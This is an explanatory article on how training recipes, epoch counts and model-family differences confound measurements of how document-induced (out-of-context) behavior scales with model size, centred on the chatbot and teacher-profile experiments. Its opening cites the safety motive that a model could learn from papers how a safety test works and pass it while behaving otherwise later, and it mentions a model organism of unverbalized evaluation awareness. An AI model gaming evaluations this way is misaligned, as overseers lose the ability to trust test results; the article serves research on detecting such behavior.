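# Confounds in measuring how document-induced behavior varies with model size

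## What do these experiments measure, and what did they report about model size?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. Some of those documents are about language models, such as research papers on how laboratories test them, news stories, and forum posts about what a particular chatbot does. A model trained on such text learns facts about AI systems much as it learns facts about other subjects. Since 2023, researchers have asked whether it can learn behavior in the same way. For example, if a model is trained on the statement that a certain chatbot answers in German, without examples of it doing so, will the model answer in German when a user addresses it as that chatbot?

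Document-induced behavior is behavior that a model shows because training documents described it, with no examples of it in training and no instruction in the prompt (the text a user gives the model). Interest in it comes largely from AI safety. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) worried that a model could learn from published papers how a safety test works and then pass the test on first meeting it, however it behaved afterwards. They hoped to predict such an ability by measuring a simpler version of it in models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend.

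That plan depends on the size trend, meaning how a measured effect changes from smaller to larger models. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported a clear rise with model size, while Meinke and Evans, in *Tell, Don't Show*, reported almost no change. Either result could mislead if there was a confound, meaning something that changes along with model size or hides its effect.

### The vocabulary of training

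A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and model size is the count of them, usually in billions (B). Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a huge and varied body of text, and after each portion an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers often release a model family, which is a set of base models of different sizes under one name. One example is GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020. Outside researchers could use four sizes of it, with roughly 0.4B, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters, which OpenAI sold as ada, babbage, curie and davinci.

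Finetuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a small, chosen set of documents. Experimenters use it as a stand-in for pretraining when they want to know what effect those documents have, because pretraining a new model for every experiment would cost far too much.

In finetuning, a batch is the group of documents the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters, and the learning rate controls how large that adjustment is. An epoch is one complete pass through the documents, so 3,000 documents in batches of eight make 375 adjustments per epoch. The optimizer is the algorithm that turns the model's errors into adjustments; Adam and its variant AdamW are common choices. The batch size, learning rate, number of epochs and optimizer together make up the training recipe. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the documents, and experimenters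 repeat a run with several seeds to see how much a score varies by chance.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), for example, the researchers wanted a model to emit a particular marker in its answers. They wrote a fictional background in which this behavior made sense, had a language model generate a large and varied set of documents about that world, and finetuned Qwen3.5-27B on them. They used AdamW with an effective batch size of 4, seed 42, and a learning rate that warmed up over the first 3% of training and then followed a cosine decay. Like many such studies, this one used a single model size, so it can't show how the behavior varies with size.

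### What it means to act on a description

The experiments depend on the difference between a description, which states what a system does, and a demonstration, which shows the system doing it. For example, "Pangolin answers in German" is a description, and a question to Pangolin followed by a German reply is a demonstration. A model that has seen many demonstrations only has to continue a pattern to reply in German, while a model that has seen only descriptions must turn a statement about German into German sentences.

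Experimenters can also test two different things, recalling and acting. In recalling, the model states what a description said, such as naming German when asked which language Pangolin uses. In acting, the model behaves as the description said, though the prompt doesn't mention the description. Acting requires the model both to connect the name in the prompt with the description and to have the skill in question. A model told in training that a chatbot gives countries' calling codes may make the connection and still fail because it does not know the code for Zimbabwe.

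Researchers classify this as out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, explains the term as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the model's context. His example is asking a model who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born and requiring an immediate answer, with no working. Berglund and colleagues used the term somewhat more narrowly, for recalling facts learned in training and using them at test time even though the prompt does not directly point to them. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), their paper introduced the phenomenon, but they took the phrase "out-of-context" from slightly earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The narrower sense is the relevant one here.

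### The chatbot experiment

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one simple habit, and kept demonstrations of these habits out of the finetuning documents. They chose habits that a program could score automatically or almost automatically.

| Chatbot | Described habit | What counted as a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pangolin | Replies in German | A language detector classifies the reply as German |
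| Albatross | Answers questions incorrectly | ChatGPT, acting as grader, judges the reply factually wrong |
| Raccoon | Gives the antonym of an adjective | The reply contains the listed antonym or a synonym of it |
| Aardvark | Gives a country's calling code | The reply contains the right number |
| Kakapo | Extracts a name from the input | The reply opens with the name or has it in quotation marks |
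| Narwhal | Gives the sentiment of the input | The reply contains "positive" or "negative", whichever is right, and not both |
| Quokka | Always calls itself helpful, harmless and honest | The reply contains the set phrase |

In the first version, Berglund and colleagues finetuned the largest GPT-3 model on the plain descriptions, using 300 identical copies of each, for up to five epochs. They then gave it 100 test questions per chatbot. For Pangolin, for example, the test prompt included the statement that Pangolin had received the question "What's the weather like?", and the model had to write Pangolin's reply. The prompt did not mention German. Each answer scored 1 or 0, and the reported figure is the mean accuracy over the seven chatbots. The finetuned model reached at most 6%, against 2% for the same model with no finetuning, and they attributed even that difference to noise in the automatic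 grading of one task. The score was higher after one epoch than after five.

They then changed the documents in two ways. First, they had ChatGPT expand a few hand-written versions of each description into 300 paraphrases, some quite loose ("Want German? Talk to Pangolin"), because facts in real pretraining data appear in many phrasings. They checked by hand that no paraphrase contained an example of the task. Second, they added three auxiliary chatbots, each with 50 demonstrations as well as descriptions. One answered in French, and its demonstrations included a line of visible reasoning in which it noted its name and habit before replying. A model could learn from these chatbots that a chatbot's description predicts its behavior. In total there were 3,150 documents, with 300 descriptions for each of ten chatbots and 150 demonstrations.

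The improvement depended on paraphrasing the descriptions. With paraphrased descriptions and no demonstrations, the 175B model scored 17%. With demonstrations but no paraphrases, in a dataset of the same size, it stayed at the 2% baseline. A score of 17% is low but well above that baseline, and the model had seen no examples of any of the seven tasks in finetuning. Its pretraining data did include German, antonyms and calling codes, which Berglund and colleagues list among the limitations. The experiment therefore tests whether a description can elicit a skill the model already has, not whether it can teach a new one.

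The size comparison covered the four GPT-3 models and two LLaMA-1 models (the first generation of Meta's open models, at 7B and 13B), each finetuned with both additions for one epoch and with three seeds. Accuracy rose with size. On the default test prompt, the smallest GPT-3 model averaged 10% and the largest 37%, and GPT-3 accuracy rose with size under all five prompt wordings tested. The LLaMA-1 increase was much smaller, from about 22% for the 7B model to 23% for the 13B when the published per-task scores are averaged.

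They repeated the comparison on a separate set of ten tasks and found the same pattern. This is useful but not fully independent support, because they excluded tasks that the 6.7B GPT-3 model did badly on with the instruction in its prompt, and they chose as auxiliary chatbots the two whose demonstrations raised accuracy most.

When Berglund and colleagues tested recall on 50 unseen prompts, even the smallest models reached top scores given enough data. The rise with model size was therefore mostly in how well models acted on the descriptions. They also measured an in-context baseline, which is the model's score on the same task when the description is in the prompt. They put a fixed set of instruction-following examples and a plain statement of the task before each question, so that a base model would understand it was to follow the instruction. Larger models scored higher on this baseline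 too, and out-of-context scores were lower than in-context scores throughout.

Some of the rise with size must therefore come from larger models being better at antonyms and calling codes, but it is hard to say how much. Berglund and colleagues note that the lead of in-context accuracy grew between 6.7B and 175B, and that the ratio of the two scores followed no consistent pattern. They wanted larger models and less noisy runs before drawing a conclusion from the ratio.

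Models mostly failed a harder variant in which the test prompt gave only an alias for the chatbot, such as "Latent's AI assistant". They had to combine one document linking the alias to Pangolin with another linking Pangolin to German. The best model, LLaMA-1 13B, scored 9%.

### The teacher-profile experiment

In the chatbot experiment, nothing in the finetuning data contradicted the descriptions. Meinke and Evans wanted to know what happens when the data does include contradictory evidence. They imagined a model writing weather reports for 2050, which could either copy the temperatures in past reports or take account of scientific papers on climate change. The statistics of the past reports would then conflict with the statements in the papers.

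Meinke and Evans designed one of their three tasks to compare model sizes. Its demonstrations are 300 short, invented profiles of schoolteachers. Each gives the teacher's country and gender, as in "Teacher from Spain: Male", followed by a name, an age and a sentence of praise. Men make up 80% of the profiles for European countries and 20% for African countries. In half of the runs, Meinke and Evans swapped the continents so that a model's prior beliefs about teachers in either place would cancel out. When finetuned on these demonstrations alone, every model they tested learned the continental pattern and extended it fairly accurately to countries it had not seen.

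They then added descriptions of six countries that appear in no demonstration, two each in Europe, Africa and Asia. These were statements that nearly all teachers in a country are women, or that nearly all are men. If the demonstrations make European teachers mostly male and a description has Italian teachers mostly female, the two conflict when the model writes a profile for Italy. Following the demonstrations would make the teacher female about 20% of the time, and following the description about 90%. Each description came in 200 wordings, half asserting the one gender and half denying the other, so that the word "female" appearing near "Italy" could not easily account for a result.

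To score the outcome Meinke and Evans defined the direction-adjusted effect. For a given country $x$ it is

$$\text{DAE} = s \cdot \left( \log \frac{p_M(\text{female} \mid x)}{p_M(\text{male} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_D(\text{female} \mid x)}{p_D(\text{male} \mid x)} \right)$$

where $p_M$ is the probability from the model finetuned on demonstrations and descriptions, and $p_D$ the probability from a control model of the same size finetuned on demonstrations alone. Each fraction is the odds of female against male, and its natural logarithm is the log-odds. The factor $s$ is $+1$ if the descriptions for that country point to women, $-1$ if they point to men, and $0$ if it has none. A positive value thus always means that the descriptions moved the model the way they state. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. Meinke and Evans average the effect over countries and repeated runs.

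In their weather task, which they ran on the 175B GPT-3 model, the average effect was 0.34 nats. If the control model gives rain a probability of 20%, descriptions with that effect raise it to 26%. The odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Adding 0.34 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^{0.34} \approx 1.40$, which makes them 0.35, and odds of 0.35 correspond to a probability of $0.35/1.35$, or 26%.

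The same shift in nats changes a probability by fewer percentage points when the probability is near 0% or 100%. Meinke and Evans's remaining task tested whether a chat model would give medical advice when its demonstrations always showed refusals, and the effect was 0.58 nats. They equate this with a move from 1% to 3%, but the formula gives a move from 1% to about 1.8%.

On the teacher task, the descriptions had an effect at every model size, including the smallest (listed as 0.4B in the set-up and 330 million parameters in the abstract, evidently the same model). The effect stayed small, rising from 0.31 nats in the smallest of the four GPT-3 models to 0.52 in the largest, with a dip in between. Starting from 20%, an effect of 0.31 nats gives about 25% and 0.52 gives about 30%, though the largest model has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. All of these models followed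 the demonstrations far more than the descriptions.

Several checks suggest that the effect involves some grasp of meaning beyond word association. It was weaker but still present when Meinke and Evans prompted with a capital city instead of the country. It mostly persisted when they rewrote the descriptions with "men" and "women" so that the target words "Male" and "Female" never appeared beside the country's name.

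They report that the influence of descriptions "increases surprisingly little with model size" compared with how steeply scores on many other language-model tests rise. Elsewhere in the paper, they make the stronger claim that there are "no clear scaling trends". Based on the chatbot results, they had hypothesized that larger models would rely more on descriptions and less on demonstrations.

### Why the two results need not conflict

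The two papers measured rather different things. A rise with model size in one is compatible with a nearly flat line in the other, so the difference between their results does not amount to a failed replication.

To act as Pangolin, a model has to produce a whole reply of an unusual kind, and it gets no credit for being slightly more likely to do so. In the teacher task, it only has to shift some probability between two words that the demonstrations have already made likely. A small model might therefore manage a slight shift in the teacher task but be unable to produce the Pangolin reply.

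The metrics would give different results even for an identical change. If descriptions add one nat to the log-odds of the described behavior, a model that started at 1% goes to 2.7%, and a model that started at 50% goes to 73%. The two effects are equal in nats, but the second is more than ten times as large in accuracy. The controls also differ. Meinke and Evans compared each model with one of the same size that had not seen the descriptions, whereas Berglund and colleagues' 2% baseline comes from the 175B model alone.

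The largest difference is probably the competing evidence. In the chatbot experiment, the descriptions had to overcome only the model's habits from pretraining, such as answering an English question in English, and the auxiliary demonstrations encouraged the model to rely on descriptions. In the teacher experiment, the demonstrations suggested a different answer from the descriptions. If larger models learn more from descriptions but also follow patterns in demonstrations more closely, the two gains could largely offset each other and leave the direction-adjusted effect level. Meinke and Evans did not run the teacher descriptions without opposing demonstrations, so we can't tell from their data whether this happened.

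Both experiments are by now history. Their models date from 2020 to 2023: GPT-3, LLaMA-1 and its successor Llama-2, on which Meinke and Evans ran the teacher task at 7B and 13B. Evans himself describes the foundational papers of 2023 as work on weaker models, still worth reading for their designs and concepts. The widest comparison of sizes in either paper is also beyond repeating for anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, a notice to developers, gave 4 January 2024 as the date from which ada, babbage, curie and davinci would no longer be available, with two newer models in place of the four. What the experiments can still supply is a set of published numbers and a record of how the researchers obtained them, and five features of that record could have produced a size trend or concealed one:

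- one training recipe for every model size
- model families with different pretraining data
- scores stuck near zero or near perfect
- sensitivity to the wording of the test prompt
- very few model sizes

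## Is one learning rate and number of epochs fair to every model size?

Berglund and colleagues used the same settings for all four GPT-3 models they compared. This makes size the only difference between the runs, but the comparison may still not be fair, because a learning rate that suits one model can be too high or too low for a much larger one. The scores then partly reflect how well the settings suited each model.

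### Why the same update has more effect in a wider model

Developers enlarge a language model by adding layers and making each layer wider. A layer's width $n$ is how many numbers it takes in and passes on. Each output is a weighted sum of all $n$ inputs, and the weights are among the model's parameters. In the usual set-up, called standard parametrization, the weights start out random, with a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The terms of the sum have random signs and mostly cancel, so the initial output has about the same size whatever the width.

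The changes that an update makes do not cancel in this way. Adam rescales each weight's adjustment by the recent size of the error signal for that weight, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, up or down. Whether it moves up or down depends on the sign of the input it multiplies, so the $n$ small changes all push the output in the same direction:

$$\Delta z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j \approx -\eta\, s_i \sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_j|$$

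Here $x_j$ is the $j$-th input, $\Delta W_{ij}$ is the change in the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $s_i$ is $+1$ if raising output $i$ would raise the error and $-1$ if it would lower it. The sum on the right has $n$ positive terms, so it grows in proportion to $n$. At a fixed learning rate, doubling a layer's width therefore roughly doubles how much one update shifts its outputs. To keep the shift constant, the learning rate has to fall as $1/n$.

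The maximal-update parametrization, or µP, builds this correction into the model. It adjusts each kind of layer's starting weights and learning rate according to width, so that an update changes every layer's output by a similar amount at any width. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Tuning Large Neural Networks via Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer* that under µP many of the best settings stay stable as a model grows, so a developer can tune a small version and reuse its settings on the large one. The 2022 version, *Tensor Programs V*, extends the theory behind these rules from plain gradient descent to Adam and tests the rules on translation, language-model pretraining and image classification.

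That helps a developer who controls pretraining, but an experimenter who finetunes someone else's model inherits its parametrization. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) extends the analysis to this case. It covers full finetuning, which adjusts all the parameters, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a pair of small matrices beside them. For full finetuning, the paper derives the same $1/n$ rule. For the usual LoRA set-up, the learning rate falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt{n}$. The two small matrices multiply each other, so the learning rate enters the update twice, as $\eta^2 n$, and holding that constant gives the square root.

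These results are for very wide layers and rest on simplifying assumptions, including a single trainable layer and one training example at a time. The experiments in the same paper vary the size of the LoRA matrices, not the size of the model within a family, so they leave the width rule largely untested.

### How a shared rate can produce a false trend

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a small and a large model are equally good at some document-induced behavior. Each reaches 40% accuracy at its own best learning rate $\eta^*$, which is $3\times10^{-5}$ for the small model and $1\times10^{-5}$ for the large one. On either side accuracy falls off as a bell curve in the base-10 logarithm of the rate, with a standard deviation of 0.3:

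$$A(\eta) = 40\% \times \exp\left(-\frac{(\log_{10}\eta - \log_{10}\eta^*)^2}{2 \times 0.3^2}\right)$$

The two peaks are $\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$ apart, or 1.59 standard deviations. A model trained at the other model's best learning rate therefore scores $e^{-1.59^2/2} \approx 0.28$ of its peak, or about 11%.

| Shared learning rate | Small model | Large model | Apparent size trend |
|---|---|---|---|
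| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 11% | 40% | Rises |
| $1.7\times10^{-5}$ | 29% | 29% | Flat |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 40% | 11% | Falls |

The middle row shows the correct trend but understates both models. The same error can also hide a real difference between the models. If the small model's peak were 20% instead of 40%, a shared rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ would yield 20% for the small model and 11% for the large one, so behavior that really doubles with size would appear to nearly halve.

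### How far the best rate moves in practice

How much this matters depends on how far apart the peaks of real models are. The widest recent measurement is in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), by O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge of Baseten, a company that sells model training and hosting. They finetuned six Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and three Llama 3 models from 1B to 8B on four customer datasets. Each run lasted one epoch on 5,000 examples, and they tested a grid of learning rates and batch sizes. They picked the best rate by validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text of the same kind.

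The best learning rate for LoRA was $10^{-3}$ at every size, and for full finetuning it was near $3\times10^{-5}$. Fitting the best rate as proportional to $n^{-p}$, where $n$ is the model's width, gave $p = 0.27$ for Qwen3 (95% interval 0 to 0.75) and $p = 0$ for Llama (0 to 0.97). Both intervals include $p = 0$, which means no dependence on width, and exclude the theoretical $1/n$ rule, $p = 1$, though Llama's excludes it only narrowly.

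Width also varies much less than parameter count. Qwen3-32B has about nineteen times as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, but its layers are only 2.5 times as wide. The best rate for the 32B model would be 2.5 times lower under the $1/n$ rule, about 1.3 times lower with the fitted exponent, and 2 times lower with the exponent at the top of the interval. On the invented bell curve, a 32B model trained at the 1.7B model's best rate would score 17%, 37% or 24% in these three cases, instead of 40%. The fitted drift would barely show, but a drift at the top of the interval would cut the score by more than a third.

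O'Neill and colleagues found that sharing one learning rate raised the loss only slightly. At a batch size of 16, the loss was on average 0.0048 nats higher with one fixed full-finetuning rate than with the best rate on the grid, and 0.0008 nats higher with one fixed LoRA rate. (These are nats of prediction loss, a different quantity from the direction-adjusted effect.) If the loss is a guide, the bell curve above probably exaggerates the effect of a poorly matched rate. But loss may be a poor guide, because when whole replies are scored as right or wrong, a slight change in the model's probabilities can cause a large change in accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues also trained on ordinary tasks with worked examples, so their sweep doesn't show how sharply acting on a description depends on the learning rate.

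Rates that were too high caused more trouble, mostly in larger models. At the highest LoRA rate, $3\times10^{-3}$, some runs ended well above the lowest loss they had reached, and these were concentrated among the Qwen3 models of 4B and up and the 3B Llama. Another 38 runs at that rate, 16 of them on the 8B Llama, never beat the model they started from. An experimenter who picks a high shared rate because it works well on a small model therefore risks wrongly finding that the behavior stays flat or falls as models get larger. A shared rate that is too low for the small models risks a false rise with size.

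Two other findings limit how well these numbers transfer to a new experiment. O'Neill and colleagues saw the best full-finetuning rate shift by about a factor of two between datasets, in step with the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads) per example. This matters here because one-sentence descriptions of chatbots are much shorter than typical customer data. The best LoRA rate also depends on the adapter's other settings. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), with sweeps on Llama 3 models of 1B and 8B, traces LoRA's need for high rates to a multiplier on the adapter's output that experimenters usually set too low. Chen and colleagues found that with a constant multiplier the best rate falls as the adapter's rank (the inner dimension of its two matrices) grows, while with a multiplier of one over the rank it hardly changes. A LoRA study across model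 sizes needs to fix these settings and report them along with the rate.

### Why equal epochs are not equal learning

How many times a model trains on a fact in one epoch depends on how many copies of it the training file contains. Berglund and colleagues' runs without paraphrases used 300 identical copies of a sentence, so the model trained on it 300 times in one epoch and 1,500 times in five.

Berglund and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer documents to reach a given score, both at recalling descriptions and at acting on them. At a fixed number of epochs, a large model may therefore have learned most of what it is going to learn while a small one is still improving. Part of a rise in score with model size would then reflect faster learning, and training the small models for longer would shrink it. The recall results in that study fit this account, since even the smallest models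 eventually learned to recall the descriptions when given enough data. Acting on the descriptions improved less with more data, so learning speed probably does not explain the whole rise.

Longer training has its own drawbacks, though the chatbot experiment offers only weak evidence of them. In the runs without paraphrases, one epoch beat five, but Berglund and colleagues attributed even the better score to noise. O'Neill and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by training separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs on the same 5,000 examples. Validation loss was lowest at around two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, but the score that a grading model gave for the finetuned task held steady or rose through eight epochs.

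Meanwhile, the models got worse at following instructions in general. One 8B model's accuracy on a standard instruction-following test dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. This could affect document-induced behavior, because acting on a description relies on general skills that the documents do not teach.

Although larger models learn faster, O'Neill and colleagues found that the loss of the 1.7B model climbed faster after its minimum than that of the 8B models. A small model may need more exposures than a large one and also tolerate fewer, in which case no single number of epochs suits both. Adding fresh data helped different sizes about equally, with an increase from 5,000 to 15,000 examples cutting the loss by about 20% on one dataset and 8% on another at 4B, 8B and 14B. Over that fairly narrow range, giving every model the same amount of data did not favor any size.

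### The recipes of the two 2023 experiments

For the GPT-3 models, Berglund and colleagues used a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.4 times the pretraining rate, which OpenAI has not disclosed. They chose these settings because they had worked well on an earlier, simpler version of the task, and say they did not tune them for these experiments. For the LLaMA models, they used Adam with a learning rate that started at $1\times10^{-5}$ and fell linearly, and a total batch size of 512 documents on four GPUs or 1,024 on eight.

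Meinke and Evans trained Llama-2 on the teacher task for four epochs, with a constant learning rate of $1\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128. For the GPT-3 runs, they mention OpenAI's finetuning service and the data format it required, but give no learning rate, batch size or number of epochs.

The numbers of updates in this table are inferences from the stated settings, and neither paper reports them.

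| Experiment and models | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Updates (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues, GPT-3 | 0.4 × undisclosed pretraining rate | 8 | 1 | about 394 |
| Berglund and colleagues, LLaMA-1 | $1\times10^{-5}$, falling linearly | 512 or 1,024 | 1 | about 3 to 6 |
| Meinke and Evans, Llama-2 | $1\times10^{-5}$, constant | 128 | 4 | about 47 |
| Meinke and Evans, GPT-3 | not stated | not stated | not stated | unknown |

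In the chatbot experiment, both model families trained for one epoch on the same 3,150 documents, but the GPT-3 models received roughly 60 to 130 times as many updates because they used smaller batches. Their batches of 8 gave $3150/8 \approx 394$ updates, while batches of 512 gave the other family about 6 and batches of 1,024 about 3.

The LLaMA updates were also small. Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so six updates with a rate falling from $1\times10^{-5}$ can move a weight by about $3.5\times10^{-5}$ in total. O'Neill and colleagues' one-epoch runs made 313 updates at a batch size of 16, with a rate that declined from $3\times10^{-5}$, so a weight could move by up to about $4.7\times10^{-3}$, more than a hundred times as far. Yet the 13B LLaMA model gave Quokka's set phrase 98% of the time. Either a few very large batches can teach more than the number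 of updates suggests, or the runs departed from the stated settings. Berglund and colleagues published their code, which would be worth checking against the LLaMA runs before anyone relies on those scores.

Batch size could also have confounded the comparison within the LLaMA family. Berglund and colleagues do not say how many processors each model ran on. If the 13B model ran on eight and the 7B model on four, the larger model got half as many updates. That could have hidden a larger rise than the reported one of about one point. Differences in pretraining data further complicate the comparison between families.

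The four GPT-3 models shared a learning rate multiplier, but not necessarily a learning rate. If OpenAI pretrained its larger models at lower rates, the shared multiplier also gave them lower finetuning rates, which partly corrected for width. If OpenAI pretrained all four at the same rate, there was no such correction. Berglund and colleagues do not say which model size the settings had worked well on before, and settings chosen on the 175B model would favor it.

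A misfit in the learning rate could plausibly account for some of the rise from 10% to 37%, but probably not all of it. On the invented bell curve, the smallest model's learning rate would have to be about three times too high or too low to pull a true 37% down to 10%. The drift O'Neill and colleagues fitted for Qwen3 is well short of that, though the GPT-3 models span a far wider range of sizes than theirs. The case for slower learning in small models is stronger because its evidence comes from the chatbot experiment itself.

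The nearly flat line in the teacher experiment is harder to judge because the GPT-3 recipe is unknown. Meinke and Evans's demonstration-only models learned the continental pattern at every size, so no size was badly undertrained or unstable. But the recipe could still have been good enough to teach a pattern repeated across hundreds of profiles while being poorly suited to the descriptions at some sizes.

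In the Llama-2 half of that experiment, the training file held 1,200 descriptions and 300 demonstrations if it included all 200 wordings for each of the six countries. Four epochs in batches of 128 would then make about 47 updates, while the control model, trained on the 300 demonstrations alone, got about 9. The direction-adjusted effect subtracts one model's result from the other's, so it includes any effect of the extra updates. A general drift toward men or women should mostly cancel, because the descriptions point to men for some countries and to women for others. If the control learned its pattern less firmly, the effect of that would not necessarily cancel, and it could differ between the 7B and 13B models.

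### What experimenters can do about it

The most direct remedy is to train each model size at several learning rates. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of LoRA finetuning, recommends tuning the learning rate first when the budget is limited and leaving the batch size fixed. The main drawback is the extra compute. Four sizes with three seeds each take 12 runs at one learning rate and 60 at five, and the runs on the largest model use the most compute.

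Choosing the learning rate by its score on the test itself also inflates the measured accuracy. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 10% at all five rates in the sweep, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the five scores will average almost 15%, nearly 5 points above the true accuracy. If scores are noisier at one model size than at another, the inflation differs by size and creates a false trend. Berglund and colleagues chose one of their alternative prompts, though not their default, by trying several and keeping the one that scored best on a set of test questions.

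The fix is to choose the learning rate using different behaviors from those in the final test. The chatbot paper could have used its second set of ten tasks for this. Choosing by validation loss also avoids tuning on the test behaviors, and O'Neill and colleagues found that within one model, dataset and finetuning method, runs with lower loss tended to get higher grades. But loss on held-out descriptions mostly reflects how well a model has learned what the documents state, and a model can recall a description without acting on it. In the epoch runs, choosing by validation loss would also have stopped training at two epochs, when grades were still holding steady or rising.

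Instead of fixing the number of epochs, an experimenter could train each model to the same training loss or recall score, which accounts for differences in learning speed. Equal loss is a poor measure, though, because a large model predicts English better before finetuning and so reaches a given loss on the documents having learned less about the chatbots. Equal recall is a better measure, but recall scores soon reach their maximum, after which they can't be used to distinguish models. A small model may also need so many epochs to reach the target score that its general skills erode.

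Whether to equalize recall across model sizes depends on what the size trend is for. Equalizing is right for testing whether larger models are better at turning a known fact into behavior. But if the aim is to predict what larger models will pick up from the same published papers, their faster learning is part of the answer and should not be removed, since developers don't give a small model extra copies of a document in pretraining until it catches up. Berglund and colleagues wanted a forecast, which favors equal exposures, with a learning rate that suits each size.

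Experimenters also have to decide what to report from a sweep. The best point for each size is a single number that shows what a model can do under good conditions, but it hides how narrow those conditions are, and selection inflates it. The full curve of accuracy against learning rate shows whether the large model leads at every rate or only at some, and in the invented example it would show that the two models are equal. However, it gives readers no single figure to extrapolate, and if the curves cross, readers have to decide which part matters.

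A smaller check, which would catch the worst cases, is to rerun only the smallest and largest models at a third of the shared learning rate and at three times that rate. With three seeds, this takes 12 more runs, as many as the original four-size comparison. If the larger model still leads when each model is at its best of the three rates, a poorly matched learning rate is unlikely to explain the lead. In the invented example, the lead would disappear. Neither 2023 paper reports this check, and since OpenAI has withdrawn the four GPT-3 models, outsiders can now run it only on the LLaMA and Llama-2 models.

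## Can models from different families be placed on one size scale?

Meinke and Evans ran the teacher task on two models of nearly equal size from different developers. The descriptions had an effect of 0.36 nats in OpenAI's GPT-3 at 6.7B parameters and 1.46 nats in Meta's Llama-2 at 7B. For a country where the demonstrations put the chance of a female teacher at 20%, the first effect raises that chance to 26% and the second raises it to 52%. Across the GPT-3 family, from 0.4B to 175B parameters, the effect went only from 0.31 to 0.52 nats. The gap between the two developers' models was therefore about five times the gap between the smallest and largest GPT-3 models.

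The gap persists in other versions of the task, so one unlucky batch of runs is unlikely to explain it. The effects were 0.09 and 0.35 nats when the prompt contained a capital city instead of a country. They were 0.29 and 1.06 nats when the descriptions avoided the words "male" and "female", although the Llama-2 figure for that version comes from four runs instead of eight.

### What changes along with the family name

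Llama-2 7B and the GPT-3 model of similar size trained on different amounts of text, and the text itself differed. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, lists eight models from 125M to 175B parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9B models on 550 billion tokens and described this as about a quarter of Llama-2's total, which would make Llama-2's total roughly two trillion. If so, Llama-2 7B trained on about seven times as much text as the GPT-3 model.

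The families also use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, and this slightly affects the scoring. A word that is one token in one family may be two in another. In their weather task, Meinke and Evans scored only the first token of "Sunny" because GPT-3 produced it as "Sun" followed by "ny".

The tokenizer also changes the parameter count, because a model stores a separate list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes XGLM, a multilingual family that copies several GPT-3 designs but has a larger vocabulary. With 24 layers of width 1,024, the GPT-3 model has about 355M parameters and the XGLM model has 564M. The gap is proportionally smaller at the top of the XGLM range, where the GPT-3 model has 6.7B parameters and the XGLM model has 7.5B. Two models can also have similar parameter counts but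 different shapes. For example, XGLM's 2.9B model has 48 layers of width 2,048, while GPT-3's 2.7B model has 32 layers of width 2,560.

Finally, the finetuning recipes may have differed, but we can't check because Meinke and Evans gave no settings for GPT-3. Any of these differences, alone or together, could have produced the gap. The data can't separate their effects because they include only one model from each family at this size.

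There is a strong case for comparing models from different families by general ability instead of parameter count. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first LLaMA models, the 13B model outperformed the 175B GPT-3. The two would be close together on an ability scale, although GPT-3 has more than ten times as many parameters.

Ability doesn't explain the whole gap on the teacher task. If Llama-2 13B is at least as capable as the LLaMA-1 model it replaced, it should rank level with or above GPT-3 175B on an ability scale. Yet its effect was 0.99 nats, against 0.52 for the 175B model. Within Llama-2, the 13B model showed a smaller effect than the 7B model, which also fits poorly with an ability scale.

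### How pooling families makes or reverses a trend

The table shows the result of pooling all the models in Meinke and Evans's data, regardless of family. Each figure is the slope of a straight line fitted to the effect against the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count. These fits do not appear in their paper.

| Models in the fit | Change in effect per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, all four sizes | +0.10 nats |
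| GPT-3, 0.4B to 6.7B | +0.05 |
| Llama-2, 7B and 13B | −1.75 |
| GPT-3 0.4B to 6.7B, plus both Llama-2 models | +0.57 |
| Llama-2 7B and 13B, plus GPT-3 175B | −0.60 |
| All six models | +0.17 |

The fourth row is the most worrying. An experimenter limited to models of 13B or smaller would find that the effect rises steeply with size, although it is almost flat across the GPT-3 models in the fit and falls across the Llama-2 models. The rise appears because the small models all come from the family with weak effects and the larger ones mostly come from the family with strong effects. If Llama-2 instead supplies the smaller models and GPT-3 the largest, the same data show a steady fall, from 1.46 to 0.99 to 0.52.

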